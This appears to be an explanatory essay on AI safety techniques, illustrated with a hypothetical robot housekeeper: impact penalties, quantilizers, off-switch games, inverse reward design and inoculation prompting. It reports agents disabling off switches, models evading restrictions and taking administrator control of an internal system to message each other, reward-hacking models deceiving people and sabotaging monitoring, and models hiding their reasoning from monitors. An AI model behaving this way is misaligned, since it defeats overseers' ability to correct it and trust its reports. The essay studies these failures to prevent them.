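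Suppose a robot has three extra goals and could get 10 points on each. Smashing the vase would cut one of them to 1, a change of 9 out of 30, or 0.3. Multiplying that by λ, which the researchers set to 0.67 by default, gives a penalty of 0.2 points. If crossing the room earns 1 point and going round the vase loses only 0.05, the robot goes round because it keeps more points that way.

The extra goals can be unrelated to vases. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their grid worlds. They think this works because one action often affects many goals. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

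Protecting the family is harder than protecting the vase. Relative reachability counts the states that the robot can reach. If the robot evicts the family but can open the door at any time, it can still reach a state where the family is in the house. The penalty for the eviction is then small, even if the door stays shut for years. Attainable utility preservation should do better, because it penalizes gains in the robot's abilities as well as losses, and a robot with the house to itself could pursue many goals more easily.

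Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses so that the penalty covers an agent that avoids being shut down. Such an agent keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't count this. In their test, an agent with the full penalty left the off switch alone, while one with a penalty only on losses disabled it. A simpler agent that couldn't look several steps ahead also disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a penalty on gains can also hold an agent back from changes that people want.

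Both methods compare the present with a baseline, and the starting state is an obvious choice. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, and without a penalty it usually left the sushi alone. With a penalty measured from the starting state, it took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be an irreversible change.

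In Ham's house, this penalty could be worse than no penalty at all. The family eats the bread, uses up the soap and wears out the carpet. A robot that loses points for every such change from the starting state has a reason to remove the family from the house, even if nobody has asked it to clean.

The baseline could instead be the state the world would be in if the robot had never acted. The customer can then eat undisturbed, but the robot may undo its own work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt. A housekeeper with this baseline might likewise put the dirt back after being rewarded for cleaning the floor.

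Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that one step avoids both problems. The table shows what happened with relative reachability, in a version that also counts delays:

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent takes it away | The agent saves it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent leaves it alone | The agent saves it, then puts it back |
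| The world if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent leaves it alone | The agent saves it |

Even this baseline works only if doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot driving along a winding road. If the robot did nothing at any moment, the car would crash. Spilling coffee on the seats is minor compared with a crash, so the robot isn't penalized for it.

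Relative reachability also requires a calculation for every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much bigger than a grid world. Attainable utility preservation needs only the extra goals, but someone has to choose λ. If λ is too low, side effects return. When it was above 1, Turner's agents never finished the job. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the system is in use, with a guarantee on how often bad outcomes happen in the long run.

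### Settling for a good plan

In the table of five plans, the robot always took the top plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an alternative called a quantilizer, by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher. A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as what human cleaners do. It ranks them by how well they meet the stated goal, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random.

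Suppose the collection contains 10,000 cleaning jobs, and in one of them the cleaner locked the family out. With *q* at 0.01, the robot keeps the 100 jobs that left the house cleanest. The lockout is among them, since an empty house is the cleanest, but the robot has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. A robot that always picked the top-ranked job would lock the family out every time.

The general rule is that a quantilizer never makes a plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the collection:

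chance of choosing a plan ≤ how common the plan is ÷ *q*

The same limit applies to damage of any kind. If human cleaners cause an average of £2 of damage per job, a robot with *q* set to 0.01 will cause an average of at most £200 per job. The main attraction of the method is that nobody has to say in advance what the damage might be.

Still, 1 in 100 is a high risk for a robot that works every day. If it picks a new plan each morning, the chance of at least one eviction within a year is about 97%. Raising *q* to 0.1 lowers the daily risk to at most 1 in 1,000 and the yearly risk to about 31%, but the robot then picks from the top tenth of plans and cleans less well. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they face the same choice repeatedly.

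The limit also depends on how safe the jobs in the collection are. If one cleaner in 200 throws away everything left lying about, and those jobs rank near the top, a robot with *q* at 0.01 could do the same half the time. In the railway example, where all four outcomes start out equally likely, a quantilizer with *q* at one quarter would cause a crash every time, because the crash makes up the whole top quarter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trustworthy heap would come from.

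*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed goals. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, so a system trained to maximise the reward stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

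Carey built the quantilizers by training them to imitate only the human attempts that scored highest on the flawed goal. In all three tasks, they did better than the systems that maximised the reward. But they were clearly better than plain imitation of all the attempts only in the hopping task, and only with *q* at 0.01; in the other two tasks they did somewhat worse. So most of the benefit came from staying close to what people do.

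When *q* is 1, a quantilizer imitates, which is roughly how the home robots of 2026 learn. A quantilizer with a lower *q* is worth having only if its ranking improves on imitation without bringing the gaming back. Carey shows that a quantilizer's guarantee is the best available when the stated goal may overrate plans but can't underrate them by much. If the goal can badly underrate good plans, either imitation or full maximisation has a better guarantee. According to a comment on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem.

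### Leaving the robot unsure

In Case's simple tree, the robot destroyed the off switch because it had a payoff of its own to protect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know what that is. Suppose it is considering a day outdoors for the family. It thinks the plan is worth either +5 or −50 to them, with equal chances. It has three options:

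- If it acts at once, the expected value is half of 5 minus half of 50, or −22.5.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it announces the plan and waits, the family will allow it if it is worth +5 and press the switch if it is worth −50. The expected value is half of 5 plus half of 0, or 2.5.

The robot therefore waits and leaves the switch alone. If the family presses it, the robot learns that the plan was bad and has no reason to carry it out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that the plan is good.

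This works only if the family rarely makes the wrong decision. Suppose they are equally likely to be wrong whether the plan would turn out well or badly. With the figures above, once they are wrong more than about 9% of the time, waiting is worth less than 0 and the robot would switch itself off instead, which is safe but makes it useless.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that when the family can be wrong, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some doubt about its plan. But a little doubt may not be enough. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 8 on average. Waiting for the family to decide is worth 9 if they are always right, but less than 8 if they are wrong more than one time in ten, which gives the robot a reason to disable the switch.

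Asking must also have no downside. In the last example, waiting is only 1 point better than acting, so the robot wouldn't ask if it expected the question to annoy the family by more than 1 point.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the robot must be uncertain about the right things. In one of Carey's games, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. But one robot in ten has a plus in its code where there should be a minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain and still listens to the human, but because both values are higher than 1, it takes the risky action whatever the human says. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 gained in the best outcome.

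An off switch that the robot can choose to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason, by its own calculations, to obey it. A switch that works regardless of what the robot decides restores a positive result, unless the robot can find a way around it. Carey argues that people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, so the switch shouldn't depend on the design being free of mistakes.

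The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code that will delete a person's unwanted files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

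| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it is. A person with version 1 refuses, because allowing the code is worth −1 on average, while one with version 2 agrees and gets 2 on average, so the overall average is 1. That rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code. An assistant that shares the person's interests will therefore sometimes bypass a perfectly rational person.

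Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always safely defer to a person who knows everything it knows. But a robot housekeeper that is alone in the house all day knows a good deal that the family doesn't. The researchers also found cases in which telling the family more, or the robot less, makes the robot ask less often.

### Treating the order as a clue

A robot's uncertainty about its goal can also come from a model of how people write goals. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the stated goal as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot assumes that the designer chose a goal that works well where they tested it, so any intended goal that would have led to the same choice there remains possible.

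Suppose the manufacturer wrote the goal "maximise cleanliness" for an empty show flat. The goal would have worked equally well there whether or not the manufacturer cared about people, because no people were there. When the robot arrives at Ham's house, it therefore considers two possibilities: either only cleanliness counts, or putting people out loses 200 points. If it judges each plan by its worst case, keeping the family out for good scores 99 − 200, or −101, while proper cleaning scores 70 either way, so it cleans. The show flat had no schoolbags either, so similar reasoning protects those.

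The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer wrote a goal for a world of grass and dirt, and the robot then entered a world that also contained lava. When the method was combined with cautious planning, the robot avoided the lava, even when the designer had given it no way to label lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, including maximising the worst case for a whole route or for each state along it.

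The method's main weakness, according to Krakovna and colleagues, is that it assumes the goal is correct in the place where the designer tested it. If a family was in the show flat and the designer forgot to mention them in the goal, the robot would conclude that the designer didn't mind what happened to them. Worst-case planning could also make the robot overly cautious, since nearly every home contains something that wasn't in the show flat.

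Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies caution during training. The method keeps several estimates of how good an action is, along with ratings from several people, and reduces the reward wherever the estimates or the ratings disagree. In grid worlds with simulated raters, it cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. But Singha assumes the reward is most likely to be wrong where the estimates or raters disagree. If a covered camera shows every rater the same spotless picture, their ratings will agree even though the reward is wrong.

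### Changing the goal along the way

People don't have to get the goal right at the start if they can correct it while the robot works. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human can give the robot a new goal at regular intervals or switch it off.

Suppose the robot has raised cleanliness to 2.85 while the family's freedom is still 1. It has used up the spare resources, and a small amount of them would now add about six times as much value if used for freedom instead of cleanliness. The family therefore changes the robot's goal to freedom. The robot moves resources away from cleaning, and the value rises from 3.85 to its maximum of 4.61 when both attributes reach 2.30. The family should then switch the robot off, because if it kept pursuing only freedom, it would let the house get filthy.

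Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works as long as the goal always names the things that would currently add the most value for the resources they use. Each small gain in the robot's score is then a gain for the family. The process leads to the best possible state if the robot also leaves untouched everything the goal leaves out, and if the goal each time pairs the thing that would add the most value for its resources with the one that would add the least.

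The proof assumes that the robot wastes nothing: it reduces the family's freedom only to free up resources for something the goal mentions. A wasteful robot might take away much of their freedom for a tiny gain in cleanliness, and in the worst case the only safe response is to switch it off immediately. The robot must also work slowly enough for the family to keep up. An eviction takes a few minutes, so if the family reviewed the goal only on Sundays, the robot could evict them before the next review.

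Regularly revising the goal depends above all on the robot letting people change it. Revision therefore can't replace the robot's uncertainty about what people want, as in the off-switch game, or an off switch that works whatever the robot thinks.

### Changing what training rewards

Developers can also try to stop training from rewarding tricks, most directly by repairing the grader. Rogero finds general agreement that tests with fewer loopholes lead to less gaming, but concludes that developers usually can't close every loophole. For example, when the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get round the restriction.

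Rogero also writes that, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for managing software for more than two months. At first they used it to pass messages to each other, and later they gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked their access, fixed the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days, the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system.

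Better graders help stop the housekeeper from faking measures, but not from evicting people. Giving a model an honest way to give up on an impossible task can also help, though it hasn't worked for every model.

Gaming that goes uncorrected in training can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models which had learned to game their tasks became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations, but not from more complex tasks.

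Inoculation prompting is an attempt to break this link. During training, developers tell the model that gaming the task is acceptable. Suppose a housekeeper in training puts a towel over its camera and earns full marks. If its orders forbade tricks, the full marks teach it that disobedience is rewarded, but if its orders allowed tricks that day, it has only done what people permitted. The developers also find out that their grader gives a covered camera the same marks as a clean room.

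Rogero considers inoculation prompting one of the more successful remedies, but says that researchers don't understand well why it works. Rogero also cites *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026), which reports that common remedies can hide the bad behaviour, so that it appears only in certain contexts. The Anthropic researchers recommend inoculation prompting as one safeguard among several. A robot trained this way would still need to be told, in Ham's house, that tricks are no longer fine, and warnings in prompts have had mixed results.

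Developers also use AI systems to check models' written reasoning for signs of gaming. But a model that loses reward whenever these systems flag its reasoning may learn to hide that reasoning and keep gaming.

### A robot that wants to be switched off

Slime Mold Time Mold's August 2026 blog post, *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment*, suggests using the shortcuts instead of preventing them. It notes that in many recorded cases of specification gaming, the agent ends its own game. One agent playing Road Runner, for instance, killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. The post proposes building AI systems whose final goal is to be switched off. People would make it slightly inconvenient for the system to switch itself off, and promise to switch it off once the job was finished.

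The proposal reverses the usual argument about off switches, because a robot whose goal is to be off has no reason to guard its switch, gather resources or make copies of itself. If it escaped human control, it would shut itself down. The bloggers add that this goal is easy to state and can easily be checked by giving the system a switch and seeing whether it presses it.

The bloggers call the idea "Meeseeks alignment", after creatures in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that exist to complete one task and then vanish. They admit that in the cartoon, the creatures decide it would be easier to kill the person who summoned them than to finish a difficult task. For the plan to work, doing the job must be easier for the system than switching itself off, and switching itself off must be easier than harming anyone. This must be true of every job, including cleaning a carpet with a stain that nobody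 can remove. The bloggers also consider a milder version, in which the system only wants to sleep, but they worry that it might kill everyone who could wake it.

Even if the order held, the family might not be safe. Ham's robot would try to finish cleaning as soon as possible, and locking the family out could be the quickest way to get the house clean. The robot would then switch itself off, which would at least stop the harm from growing, but the family would still be locked out.

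The right amount of inconvenience is also hard to set. In his 2017 paper, Carey considered a robot that gets a large reward for shutting down. The robot obeyed the off switch even when its goal was faulty, but it also shut down when its goal was correct, which made it useless.
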